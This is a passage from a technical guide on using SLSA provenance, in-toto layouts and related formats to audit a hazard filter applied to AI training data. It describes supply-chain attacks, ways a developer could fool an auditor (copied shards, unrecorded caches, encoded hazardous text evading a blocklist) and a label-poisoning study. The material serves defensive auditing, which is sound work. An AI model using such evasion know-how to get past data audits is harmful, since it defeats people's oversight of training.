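        {"name": "build.log", "digest": {"sha256": "08d4..."}}
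      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject identifies the finished file by its digest. A build that produces several files can list them all here.

The build type points to a published description of how the platform runs this kind of build. Here, it might explain that the platform fetches the repository at the given tag and follows the instructions in the workflow file. Without that description, a verifier wouldn't know what "workflow" or "ref" meant.

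External parameters are the values the tenant chose. The platform records them but doesn't check whether they are appropriate, so the verifier has to. At level 3 the list must be complete, with no other way for an outsider to influence the build. SLSA gives the example of a project owner who logs in to a build machine, supposedly to debug it, and alters the build in progress. At level 3 the login would have to appear among the external parameters, and it wouldn't match what the verifier expected.

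Internal parameters are values the platform sets, such as the version of the operating system image. They are optional. A verifier who already trusts the platform does not need to check them, but a rebuilder might need them to recreate the environment.

The resolved dependencies field lists the files that the build fetched, with their digests. In the example, it records the commit that the tag v2.1 pointed to at the time, since someone could later move the tag to a different commit. Even at level 3, SLSA requires only that the platform make a best effort to list every dependency, so the build may have used a library that isn't listed. The recorded commit can also differ from the source that was built, as happened with freezegun, whose release process changed the source partway through.

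The builder identity represents everything and everyone the verifier has to trust, including the platform's hardware and staff. It alone determines the Build level. If a platform can run builds in both a hardened mode and a less secure one, it must give each mode its own identity.

The remaining fields help engineers investigate a build later. The metadata contain the run's identifier and its start and finish times, which help them find the right logs. Byproducts are files that the build made but that aren't part of the release, such as the log. An older version of the format also had a field for declaring a build reproducible. Version 1.0 removed that field, and the builder's identity implies reproducibility instead.

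Producers can make provenance much easier to check by using few external parameters. If Acme passed its compiler settings as parameters, a verifier would need to know the right settings for every release. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a file in the repository instead, so that a verifier who checks the repository and commit has also checked the settings. This would also work for a hazard filter's threshold.

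### Checking a record against expectations

Provenance protects users only if someone compares it with expectations, the values a verifier has decided in advance to require. Before the first check, the verifier lists the signing keys it trusts, along with the platform each key may sign for and the highest level it will accept from that platform. For example, a cautious verifier might accept a platform only at level 2 even if the platform claims level 3.

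For each file, the verifier then takes these steps:

1. Check that the signature is valid and comes from a key on the list. SLSA treats a record from an unknown signer as level 1 at most.
2. Compute the file's digest and compare it with the subject.
3. Compare the builder identity, the build type, the source repository and all the external parameters with the expected values. Reject the file if any of them differs or if the record contains a parameter that the verifier doesn't recognise.

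The third step matters because an attacker can often obtain a perfectly genuine record. Suppose Mallory copies Acme's public repository to another account, which developers call making a fork, and adds code that steals passwords. In a separate attack, Mallory obtains permission to start Acme's official builds but can't change the source. The release workflow happens to accept optional compiler settings, so Mallory supplies one that switches off a security check in the finished program. These are the results:

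| Check | Expected value | Build from the fork | Build with an extra parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A key of the hosted platform | Pass | Pass |
| Digest | The downloaded file's digest | Pass | Pass |
| Builder and build type | The hosted platform and its usual workflow | Pass | Pass |
| Repository | acme/tally | Fail: mallory/tally | Pass |
| Other external parameters | A release tag and release.yml | Pass | Fail: unexpected compilerFlags |

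In both cases the platform worked correctly and the provenance is accurate. A verifier that checked only the signature and digest would have accepted both programs, and one that ignored unfamiliar fields would have accepted the second. A filter run at a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.80 would fail verification in the same way, as long as the record included the threshold.

Verifiers can get their expectations in several ways. They can accept the first version they see and raise an alarm if a later version's provenance looks different, which gives no protection if the first version was bad. The producer can tell them what to expect, over a channel that an attacker can't easily imitate. Or they can get the expected repository from the package's name, as in the Go programming language, where the name is the repository's location. Attackers may also target the expectations themselves. If Mallory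 can add mallory/tally to the list of accepted repositories, every later check will pass, so SLSA suggests that two people approve any change to the list.

A package registry can run the check when a developer uploads a file, which protects all of its users at once. The upload check doesn't protect them if someone compromises the registry afterwards, unless they check again when they download the file.

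### Trusting platforms or repeating the work

SLSA's approach is to "trust platforms, verify artifacts". Assessing a build platform is slow and expensive because someone has to study its design, its staff's access and how it handles keys, whereas a computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second. If a thousand packages come from one platform, specialists can assess the platform once, and software can then check all thousand provenance records. The approach works best with few platforms, since each additional one needs its own assessment and gives attackers another target.

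A rebuilder checking the same thousand packages has to repeat a thousand builds, all of which must be deterministic. But rebuilding can expose a compromised build platform, whose false provenance would pass all the checks above.

SLSA allows rebuilding on independent platforms as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't require it. One concern is that rebuilders may be less independent than they seem. If they all run the same software, an attacker could compromise every one of them with a malicious build request that exploits a flaw in it. Debian's rebuilders would share this risk to the extent that they all run rebuilderd. For independent rebuilds of closed-source software, the owner must either show the code to outsiders or maintain several build systems of its own, which is likely to be too expensive, according to SLSA. SolarWinds did set up several build systems, but only after attackers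 had compromised its build process.

The two approaches can also be combined. At level 2, a platform may produce the signed provenance during the original build or later, through a reproducible build. Suppose an Acme engineer built tally on a laptop. A hosted platform could later build the same commit, obtain an identical file and sign provenance for its own build. Since the two files have the same digest, the record also applies to the laptop's file, and users no longer need to know anything about the laptop. A well-designed group of independent rebuilders could meet the requirements of every Build level. Rebuilding is valuable for data processing because a filter run that nobody recorded properly could still get a trustworthy record later, if someone kept the inputs and the run is reproducible.

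### How far people use the records

Debian builds its packages on its own machines and signs the results, whereas programming-language registries accept files that developers have built anywhere. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys the evidence these registries attach to their files. Many have introduced trusted publishing, in which an automated release process identifies itself to the registry with a short-lived credential instead of a permanent password-like token. Because the registry can then identify which process uploaded a file, provenance becomes easy to produce.

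Provenance records vary between package registries. The JavaScript registry npm introduced optional SLSA provenance in April 2023 and has generated it by default for trusted publishing since July 2025. It still limits provenance to builds on GitHub's and GitLab's hosted machines. PyPI made attestations generally available in November 2024, but the standard release tool generates PyPI's own type, which records which trusted publisher uploaded the file. The attestation for a recent version of pip, Python's standard installer, is of this type and lacks the build parameters that a verifier would want to compare with expectations. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, also began accepting attestations in November 2024, and its developers added automatic attestations in April 2026.

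Provenance records can help investigators even when they don't prevent an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for computer vision, and published several malicious releases. The first releases came through the project's real release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart. An installer that required attestations would have blocked only the later batch.

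Adoption has been slow partly because SLSA is hard to put into practice. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 SLSA-related issues on GitHub, which identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles. Checking provenance is also a burden for users. The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, have signed their container images for years. Those signatures show that an image went through the official release process, but not how it was built. Projects can attach provenance to record this, but Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) points out that users would then need to know the right builder, signer and repository for every project, and that few people check in practice. Kubernetes is therefore introducing signed verification summaries, which let users check one statement instead but require them to trust whoever did the checking.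 PyPI has taken the simpler step of adding a security tab that presents a package's provenance more clearly to human readers, as described in OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026).

Most installation tools don't yet perform much simpler checks reliably. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) describes research at the security company Trail of Bits that tested whether 25 package managers would detect a compromised registry. Ryan ran each one in a container, intercepted its network traffic and inserted malicious code into the packages it downloaded. The attack succeeded if the sample project ran that code. The simulated attacker controlled the registry's web servers but not its private signing keys.

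Only two of the 25, Go and vcpkg (a tool for C and C++ libraries), verified every package they downloaded. Nine more, including npm and the Python tools uv and Poetry, did so if the project had a lockfile, which lists the exact versions of its dependencies and usually their digests. Another five, including pip, needed both a lockfile and extra steps from the developer. The remaining nine didn't detect tampering even with a lockfile, or had no lockfile. Only Go checked signatures by default. Six others could after some configuration, nine had missing or incomplete checks, and nine had no signatures to check.

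A hazard filter's developer should therefore not assume that Python's standard installer will detect a swapped library. Using uv or Poetry with a lockfile would catch a swap made after the developer recorded the digests, but not an earlier one, as Nesbitt explains in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026).

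## in-toto: step records checked against a signed plan

A SLSA provenance record describes one build, but a data pipeline has several steps, and someone could replace the files between steps even if each step is secure. In 2016 attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, and sent visitors to an altered disk image. Every package in the image carried a signature, but nothing made users check the image as a whole, and within hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) cite this case in *in-toto* (Latin for "as a whole") to argue that users need evidence covering the whole chain, showing that the right people performed the right steps and that nobody changed the files in between.

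### The plan, the records and the final check

in-toto has three roles. The project owner writes and signs the plan, called the layout. A functionary, either a person or an automated system, performs a step and signs a record of it, called a link. The client, who wants to use the finished product, checks the links against the layout.

The layout contains an expiry date, the functionaries' public keys and a list of steps. For each step it gives the keys that may sign, the number of signers needed, the expected command, and rules for the step's materials (input files) and products (output files). A link record contains the step's name, the command, the name and digest of every material and product, and byproducts such as error messages.

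The client's software then works through these checks:

1. Confirm that the project owner signed the layout and that it hasn't expired. The client must already have the owner's public key from a source it trusts.
2. For each step, discard any link record without a valid signature from a permitted key. Stop if too few remain.
3. Apply the rules for materials and products.
4. Run any inspections, which are extra commands that the layout tells the client to run on its own machine, and apply the rules to their results.

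Under version 1.0 of the in-toto specification (in-toto, 2023), a command that differs from the expected one produces only a warning, because engineers often add harmless options and an attacker can make a malicious program run under the expected name. So if a developer set the hazard filter's threshold on the command line, a run at 0.95 instead of 0.80 would still pass.

### How the rules work

The rules resemble those of a firewall. The verifier queues all of a step's materials and applies the material rules in order, then does the same for the products. When a rule accepts a file, the verifier removes it from the queue, so later rules don't apply to it.

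| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| MATCH | Accepts a file if another step's record lists the same name and digest |
| CREATE | Accepts a product that was not among the step's materials |
| MODIFY | Accepts a product that was also a material, if its digest has changed |
| DELETE | Accepts a material that is not among the step's products |
| ALLOW | Accepts any file whose name fits the pattern |
| REQUIRE | Fails unless the queue contains a file with this exact name |
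| DISALLOW | Fails if any file still in the queue fits the pattern |

Only REQUIRE and DISALLOW can cause a failure. When MATCH finds no counterpart for a file, it leaves the file in the queue, and every list ends with an implicit rule that allows whatever remains. Project owners should therefore end each list with "DISALLOW *", where the asterisk stands for any name. The specification recommends this, but its worked examples omit the line, so a layout copied from them would let unexpected files through. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* includes the line.

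### A layout for the filter pipeline

A layout for the running example needs two steps, "filter" and "tokenise-and-shuffle". The version below shortens the keys and leaves out the signature, the expected commands, the programs and the tokeniser's vocabulary file.

```json
{
  "_type": "layout",
  "expires": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "keys": {"key-F": "...", "key-T": "..."},
  "steps": [
    {
      "name": "filter",
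      "threshold": 1,
      "pubkeys": ["key-F"],
      "expected_materials": [
        ["ALLOW", "raw/*"],
        ["ALLOW", "config/*"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"]
      ],
      "expected_products": [
        ["CREATE", "filtered/*"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"]
      ]
    },
    {
      "name": "tokenise-and-shuffle",
      "threshold": 1,
      "pubkeys": ["key-T"],
      "expected_materials": [
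        ["MATCH", "filtered/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "filter"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"]
      ],
      "expected_products": [
        ["CREATE", "training/*"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"]
      ]
    }
  ],
  "inspect": []
}
```

The "threshold" here is the number of signers and has nothing to do with the classifier's threshold of 0.80.

Suppose the tokeniser picks up one shard from an old folder of unfiltered text. Its link record now lists 10,001 materials. The verifier looks up each one among the 10,000 products in the filter's link record:

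| Material of the second step | Digest in its record | Digest in the filter's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| filtered/shard-00000 | 3f9a... | 3f9a... | MATCH accepts it |
| filtered/shard-00001 | 81c4... | 81c4... | MATCH accepts it |
| ...the other 9,998 filtered shards | | the same in each case | MATCH accepts them |
| old/shard-00417 | c2d8... | No such file | DISALLOW * fails |

One file remains in the queue, so the whole verification fails with an error that identifies the foreign shard. Verification would also fail if someone overwrote the real filtered/shard-00417 with the unfiltered text, because the names would match but the digests would not, and the file would stay in the queue. Without the final DISALLOW line, both mistakes would pass.

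The layout doesn't detect missing shards. If the tokeniser skipped 500 of the filtered shards, every file it did read would still match. REQUIRE rules could detect the omission, but each one takes a single exact filename, so the layout would need 10,000 of them, all placed before MATCH removes the shards from the queue. Skipped shards can't bring hazardous text into training, but they would make any statement about the size of the training corpus wrong.

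### Several signers, and checks on the client's machine

Project owners can require several functionaries to perform the same step and report the same results. If the filter has a signing threshold of two, the developer and an outside rebuilder might each run it and sign a link record listing the same 10,000 product digests. As with Debian's rebuilders, this works only if the step is reproducible.

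Signing thresholds also limit the damage from a stolen key. Someone who steals the only filter key can sign a false link record that lists unfiltered shards as the filter's products, and the MATCH rule will then accept them. A thief with only the tokeniser's key can't forge the filter's record but could still falsify the list of training shards. A thief with the project owner's key can replace the whole plan. The owner rarely needs that key, so Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend keeping it offline.

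Inspections let the client examine the product instead of relying entirely on other people's records. Datadog, which monitors customers' computer systems, uses one for the Python plug-ins it distributes. A developer first signs a link record of the source files with a key on a hardware device. An automated system then packs those files into a wheel, and a separate step signs the wheel. When a customer installs the plug-in, an inspection unpacks the wheel and compares its contents with the developer's record. An intruder who controls the build system therefore can't add code that no developer released.

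Datadog's inspection is simple because a wheel made only of Python code contains the original files unchanged. A filter also leaves most documents unchanged, so an inspection could confirm that every document in a filtered shard came from the matching input shard. That would reveal added text. To check that the filter removed the right documents, though, the auditor would have to rerun it on at least some shards.

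### Thirty past incidents

Torres-Arias and colleagues studied Datadog's deployment and two others. One is a Debian installer that accepts a package only if enough rebuilders have signed matching link records. The other is for kubesec, a tool that checks Kubernetes settings. The company Control Plane records each of kubesec's build and test steps, and a gatekeeper program checks the records before a new version can run.

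They then took 30 supply-chain incidents from 2010 to early 2019 and worked out whether each deployment would have stopped a similar one. In 23 of them the attackers had apparently not obtained any signing key, and the researchers counted all 23 as stopped. The other seven separated the deployments:

| Deployment | Incidents stopped | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 30 of 30 (100%) | None |
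| Debian rebuilders | 27 of 30 (90%) | NotPetya, Operation Red, KingSlayer |
| kubesec | 25 of 30 (83%) | The same three, CCleaner and a breach at Red Hat |

In the CCleaner attack, intruders got into the build environment of a popular clean-up tool and added a backdoor to a version that people downloaded more than 2 million times. The kubesec deployment would have missed this because it needed only one signer for each step. Debian's deployment would have caught it by comparing results from several rebuilders. Datadog's build system doesn't compile programs, so a similar intruder could not have hidden a backdoor there.

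The researchers based these percentages on published accounts of the attacks and did not replay them. The percentages also seem somewhat generous, because in seven of the 23 incidents without a stolen key, the attackers had reached a source repository. If a developer had unknowingly signed a release of altered source, all the later link records would have agreed with it. The analysis also assumes that developers are honest and their computers are not compromised. For an auditor of training data, the more useful finding is how much the results depended on having a second signer.

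In-toto added modest overhead. Its files made up about 19% of Datadog's package repository, and the researchers estimated that smaller signatures and fewer tracked files would reduce this to 13%. Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to each installation. In the worst case, the records for a plug-in were slightly larger than the plug-in because they covered 316 source files, only 12 of which were in the plug-in.

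The size of the records depends on how many files there are, not how large they are, which suits AI training data. The two link records in the running example would have about 32,000 entries in total, at roughly 110 bytes each, or 3.5 MB for a 9.6 TB dataset. Computing the digests would take much longer than checking the signatures, because it requires reading every shard in full.

Datadog has used in-toto in production since 2019, and SolarWinds adopted it when redesigning its build process after the SUNBURST attack, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *in-toto moves to the CNCF Incubator* (2022). In April 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees many open-source infrastructure projects, gave in-toto its highest maturity rating. In the announcement, the foundation named a better policy language as the next priority (CNCF, 2025).

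### From link records to attestations

A link record's fixed fields suit a list of files and a command but have no obvious place for a code review or a test result. The newer in-toto Attestation Framework separates the general parts of a record from the parts that depend on its purpose. It has four layers. The predicate contains the claim, in a format (its type) designed for that kind of claim. The statement identifies the type and ties the predicate to its subject. The envelope adds the signature, and a bundle groups several attestations.

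SLSA provenance is one predicate type, and the old link record has become another, with the products now listed as the subject. In-toto's maintainers explain the relationship in a guest post for SLSA (2023), which follows one program through six attestations that record the source checkout, a human review, the test results, the build's provenance, a trace of the files the build opened, and a compiler setting. A hazard filter could use several of these types. The trace would be especially useful because it can show which files a program read, including any its operator forgot to mention.

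Verifiers need to write their policies so that a missing attestation can never turn a rejection into an approval. The framework calls this the monotonic principle. If an auditor rejected data only when an attestation showed that some shards had skipped the filter, a developer could pass by withholding that attestation. The auditor should instead reject the data unless an attestation shows that every shard went through the filter.

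The rules in 2019 layouts cover file names and digests, so they can't check values inside the predicates of these richer records, such as a classifier's threshold. In *in-toto Policy*, the developer alanssitis described "major gaps" in layouts, particularly for attestations, and began an experimental repository to explore alternatives.

A more recent guest post for SLSA (2025) introduces in-toto Policies, which keep the MATCH and DISALLOW rules and can also test values inside predicates. Its demonstration links made-up attestations, containing real values, for the source, build and release of a JavaScript package. The policy checks that the build used the commit named in the source attestation, that the released file is the one the build produced, and that the build type is the expected one. If every check passes, the verifier signs a verification summary, and users can reject summaries older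 than a chosen limit, such as 24 hours. A policy for the hazard filter could likewise require a threshold of 0.80.

Engineers can already do much of this with Witness, a free command-line tool that TestifySec built and donated to the in-toto project. As Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Witness*, an engineer puts "witness run" and a step name in front of the usual command. Witness runs the command, records its inputs and outputs, and signs the record as an attestation, which it can also export as SLSA provenance. A separate command, "witness verify", compares the attestations with a signed policy that lists the steps, the types of attestation each one needs and the keys that may sign them. Users can add their own rules in the Rego language. If a check fails, Witness reports the reason and returns an error code, so an automated pipeline could stop before training starts.

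The project's tutorial uses the same key to sign the policy and the build. Pogorelec warns that in real use, anyone who stole the key file could then write both the evidence and the policy used to judge it. An AI developer under audit would hold that key from the start, so the same problem would exist without any theft.

### Why a passing check may not be enough

A link record contains what the signer's machine reported. With in-toto's standard tools, whoever runs a step chooses which files and folders to record. Suppose the tokeniser reads the old folder of unfiltered text, but the engineer has told the tool to record only the "filtered" folder. The link record will contain 10,000 matching materials, and the foreign shard will pass. The engineer could easily do this by mistake. The specification recommends separating the recording software from the software that performs the step, which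 makes tampering harder but doesn't guarantee a complete list. Tracing which files the program opens would help more, but Witness's tracing feature is still labelled experimental.

Deliberate falsehoods are even harder to detect. in-toto's specification assumes that project owners and functionaries are not malicious, and guarantees only that if one is caught later, others can link that person to their actions. A second signer helps only if the developer doesn't also control that signer.

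The verifier also can't check steps that the layout omits. How much this matters depends on where the missing step falls. If someone adds text to the filtered shards before the tokeniser reads them, the shards' digests change and MATCH no longer accepts them. But if someone mixes in extra data after the tokeniser has finished, no rule in the two-step layout can catch it. The auditor would have to compare the training shards in the tokeniser's link record with what the training job read.

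Even the listed steps may have weak rules. In the example layout, "ALLOW config/*" accepts any file in the configuration folder, whatever it contains. A blocklist with half its terms deleted would pass, as would a settings file with a threshold of 0.95. An artifact rule can't specify a file's expected digest, because it can only compare one record with another. The auditor could add an "approve" step before the filter and personally sign its link record, which would list the approved blocklist, classifier and settings file as products. A MATCH rule would then reject a filter run whose record listed anything else.

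A developer who writes the layout alone has little reason to add such a step. In-toto will accept a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server, and the specification leaves checking for such weaknesses to other tools. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* acknowledges that in-toto's guarantees depend heavily on how people deploy it. The auditor should therefore write the layout, or at least review and co-sign it. They should also give it a short expiry date, since in-toto by itself doesn't stop a developer from presenting an older, weaker layout that is still valid.

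## Recording a filter run as if it were a software build

Engineers designed SLSA and in-toto for programs, and they disagree about how well these tools suit data. In October 2023 Google's security team argued that they suit it well. Training turns input data into output data, so the team treated it as a build and the training data as a dependency, much like a library. It concluded, "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA." A developer could use an existing build platform for models small enough to train without specialised chips.

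In January 2025 a reviewer argued the opposite in a GitHub issue, saying that SLSA does not map well to data that changes, arrives as a stream or goes through heavy preprocessing. The issue was part of the supply-chain workstream at CoSAI (the Coalition for Secure AI), an industry group that publishes security guidance. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that SLSA and Sigstore (a set of free tools for signing software) focus on the integrity of programs and largely overlook the history of data.

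Both sides were thinking mainly of training, but a filter run is much closer to a build than training is. It reads a fixed set of files, applies a program to them and writes another set. This makes the reviewer's objections easier to answer. If the corpus keeps growing, the developer can freeze a snapshot and record its manifest, just as a build uses one commit of a repository that keeps changing. If text arrives as a stream, the developer can cut it into batches and filter each one in a separate recorded run. Heavy preprocessing adds steps, and each needs a record that lists the previous step's output among its inputs.

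Two differences between a filter run and a software build are harder to remove. First, an auditor can't read 10,000 shards the way a reviewer reads source code, so the auditor has to know where the input came from. Second, the settings matter more than in most builds, since a high enough threshold effectively turns the filter off without any change to the code. SLSA's format can record both the input's origin and the settings, but its levels require little checking of the inputs. Google's team conceded that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets.

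### The record of one filter run

Suppose the developer runs the filter on its own cluster, which acts as the build platform. For each run, the cluster starts a container with the operating system and Python libraries, checks out one commit of the filter's code inside it, and gives the container the input shards. The record below follows SLSA's format. Like Acme's record for tally, it has shortened digests and made-up identifiers, and omits the fixed fields.

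```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "filtered.manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "b7e2..."}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:hazard-filter-run-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "urn:example:repo:lab/hazard-filter",
        "commit": "a41c...",
        "container": "sha256:90d3...",
        "classifier": "sha256:e7b9...",
        "blocklist": "sha256:6d02...",
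        "threshold": "0.80",
        "inputManifest": "sha256:19fa..."
      },
      "internalParameters": {"workers": "400"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "urn:example:repo:lab/hazard-filter",
         "digest": {"gitCommit": "a41c..."}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:image:filter-runtime",
         "digest": {"sha256": "90d3..."}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:model:hazard-classifier",
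         "digest": {"sha256": "e7b9..."}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:list:hazard-terms",
         "digest": {"sha256": "6d02..."}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:data:raw-snapshot/manifest",
         "digest": {"sha256": "19fa..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:example:lab:data-cluster"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "filter-0093"},
      "byproducts": [
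        {"name": "removal-counts.csv", "digest": {"sha256": "4c88..."}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The build type points to a page that the developer has to write. It would explain how to start a run and what each parameter means, for example that the filter removes documents scoring exactly 0.80 as well as those scoring more. Writing such a page is SLSA's ordinary way of covering a new kind of build, so on this point Google's team was right that the format needs no extension. The auditor then needs an expected value for each item:

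| Item | What a wrong value could mean | Where the auditor gets the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | Different filtering code ran | The commit the auditor reviewed |
| Container | A library behaved differently | The provenance of the approved container |
| Classifier | The same document got a different score | The digest of the weights the auditor tested |
| Blocklist | Fewer documents reached the classifier | The digest of the approved list |
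| Threshold | The filter kept documents it should have removed | The agreed value, "0.80" |
| Input manifest | The run covered other text, or less of it | The record of the step that produced the snapshot |
| Output manifest | The record belongs to a different set of shards | The digest of the manifest, after checking the shards against it |

If an engineer can choose a value when launching a run, and that value can affect the output, it has to be an external parameter. The threshold is one, so the auditor's software will reject a run that sets it to 0.95. If the record listed the threshold as an internal parameter, SLSA wouldn't require a verifier to check it. The number of workers can be internal if the cluster chooses it and it doesn't affect the output.

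SLSA lets platforms omit parameters, such as a deadline or priority, if careful analysis shows they have no effect on the build. The record of a filter run should include the deadline, though, because a job that runs out of time may stop before it reaches the last few hundred shards.

The example identifies the classifier and blocklist by digest because the contents behind a name can change. If the engineer launched the run with "classifier-latest", that parameter would still match the auditor's expectation after someone had replaced the weights. SLSA normally records the name as a parameter and the digest as a resolved dependency, which an auditor could forget to check. If the cluster accepts inputs only by digest, the digest itself becomes a parameter, and every verifier has to compare it with the expected value.

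The threshold can instead be kept in a settings file in the repository, but this works only if nobody can override the file from the command line or through an environment variable. To prevent such overrides, SLSA suggests designing the platform to use the build definition as its only top-level input. The cluster would then start the filter from the same data it later signs, so any setting missing from the record would also be missing from the run.

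### Space and time

The record's subject is one manifest, which keeps the record small however many shards there are. The 10,000 digests take up 320 KB, and a Merkle proof for one shard takes 448 bytes. Written out as text with file names, the whole manifest would still be about 1 MB. Hashing the filtered shards takes more effort:

9.6 TB ÷ 1 GB per second = 9,600 seconds, or about 2.7 core-hours

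If one processor core can hash 1 GB per second, a 960 MB shard takes about a second, though actual speeds vary. With 100 cores, hashing the whole output would take a minute and a half if the storage could keep up. Hashing the input shards as well roughly doubles the work, but this still takes little compute compared with running a classifier over the same text.

The filter should compute each input digest from the bytes it is reading, and stop if the digest doesn't match the manifest. If a separate program hashes the shards beforehand, someone could replace a shard before the filter reads it. Hashing during the run also avoids reading 9.6 TB twice.

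An auditor who wants to rerun the filter on a single shard needs one more piece of information, namely which input shard it came from. The developer can build this into the Merkle tree by making each of its lowest-level values, or leaves, cover a pair of shards:

leaf = H( shard name ‖ input digest ‖ output digest )

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses a similar leaf for a set of traffic recordings, combining each recording's identifier and label with the digests of its files. Dahme also relabelled 48 of about 9,600 recordings so that trucks counted as cars, and a classifier trained on the altered dataset mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Those 48 recordings were about a quarter of the truck examples in the training set, so relabelling half a percent of a large text corpus wouldn't necessarily have as much influence. A Merkle root would have exposed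 the relabelling only if Dahme had computed it before changing the labels.

### When a truthful record describes a copy

A provenance record can truthfully list a file as a build's output even if the build only copied it. For software, checking that the build came from the right repository solves this, as in the example of Acme's file, but that check isn't enough for a filter. A working filter copies most documents unchanged, and a run that copied all of them could also come from the right repository.

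Suppose the filter can resume after a crash. Before processing a shard, it checks a storage folder for a finished version and copies it to the output if there is one. An earlier test has left 10,000 finished shards in the folder. The next run uses the approved commit, blocklist and classifier, a threshold of 0.80 and the correct input manifest, but it copies all 10,000 finished shards without scoring any documents. Every statement in the record is true and only the folder is missing from it, and SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies.

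SLSA's rules for caches would prevent this if the cluster's operators recognised the folder as a cache. A build's output must be the same whether or not it uses the cache, and SLSA recommends looking up each cached result by everything that went into it. In one example, a build system looks up compiled files by the digest of the source file alone. An attacker compiles a file with a setting that disables a password check, and later builds reuse the result. A filter that looked up finished shards only by their input digest could likewise reuse a shard from a test with a threshold of 0.95. The lookup must also include the commit, container, classifier, blocklist and threshold.

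A developer can also declare ready-made shards as the filter's input. If the filter really scores them, it will remove whatever it classifies as hazardous, wherever the shards came from. But the developer could have assembled them from undisclosed sources, or encoded hazardous text so that no blocklist term matches, planning to decode it after the filter. The auditor should therefore accept an input manifest only if it matches the recorded output of an earlier step or a published corpus with known digests, and should also check later steps. A footnote in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* points out that someone who knows only a file's digest can't copy the file. That limits outsiders, but a developer already has its own shards.

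An auditor can use the number of removed documents as a quick check for crude copying. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 5% of documents from the data for the last phase of training. If the hazard filter removed none from a similar corpus, the auditor should ask why. The byproducts include removal counts to allow this check, although a dishonest developer who controls the cluster could make the counts up.

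### Other formats for the record

Several other formats could hold some of this information. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that are useful for comparing them. An integrity claim ties a signer to the exact contents of a model, a provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim states something about the model, such as a test score. An auditor of a filter run most needs a provenance claim, but many formats designed for AI provide mainly integrity claims or inventories.

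| Format | What it ties together | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Output, parameters, known inputs and build platform | Standard fields for removal counts and for pairs of input and output shards |
| Custom in-toto predicate | Output and any facts its designer chooses | A meaning that existing tools already understand |
| C2PA manifest | A file or collection, its ingredients and a signer | Detailed guidance on recording how someone prepared a dataset |
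| OpenSSF Model Signing | A set of files and a signer | How anyone made the files |
| AI bill of materials | A model and a list of its components | Usually the steps that prepared the data, and sometimes the data's digest |
| Datasig fingerprint | A dataset and a short summary for estimating overlap | The signer, the process and proof that two datasets are identical |

SLSA provenance is the best starting point for the filter because existing software can check it. For facts that don't fit, the developer can define a custom in-toto predicate, as SLSA recommends where nothing suitable exists. Someone then has to publish the predicate's definition and write a program to check it. The developer can sign both attestations for the same output manifest, with the build details in the SLSA provenance and the removal counts and shard pairs in the custom predicate. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller,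 2025) also builds on open provenance formats, but adds trusted hardware to protect the records.

OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, lists the digest of every file in a model and puts one signature on the whole list. CoSAI prefers this to signing each file separately, which would give users many signatures to check and could let the files become inconsistent with one another. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the list can include datasets, so the developer could use OMS to sign the 10,000 filtered shards. The signature would not prove that the shards had been filtered, because 10,000 unfiltered shards could be signed just as validly. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, but signing is less advanced for data. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* treats datasets,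 and trusted provenance for training workflows, as future steps. OMS is still useful alongside SLSA, since CoSAI suggests computing one root digest for the list that a SLSA attestation can refer to.

C2PA is a standard for recording the origin of images, video and other media, and it calls the inputs to a file "ingredients". C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the idea to training data, with a manifest that lists every file in a collection and its digest. C2PA manifests are normally embedded in a photo or video, but text datasets can't hold them, so the developer would keep the manifest in a separate file. The guidance also covers the batches of data used during training, because an attacker can influence a model by changing their order. It gives much less detail on how a step such as filtering turns one version of a dataset into another.

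An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of software. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes an alternative, SPDX treats datasets as static external files, and CycloneDX can hold their digests but not the relationships between them, so neither is well suited to recording that the filtered shards came from the raw ones. Some bills also identify the data only loosely. A sample in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance and Lifecycle Assurance* (2026) gives a SHA-256 digest for a cancer-prediction model but only a name, version and identifier for its training data, so someone could alter the data without invalidating that entry.

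*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes bills of materials stronger by having the training platform observe each job, hash the datasets and the model, and sign the result. Users have to choose from a few approved training workflows, because running their own code could falsify the record. The bill covers only the training step, so in the running example it would identify the 2,000 training shards but contain no evidence of how the developer had filtered them. Bills that a tool compiles after training are weaker still, because they can't reveal preprocessing that the developer didn't report.

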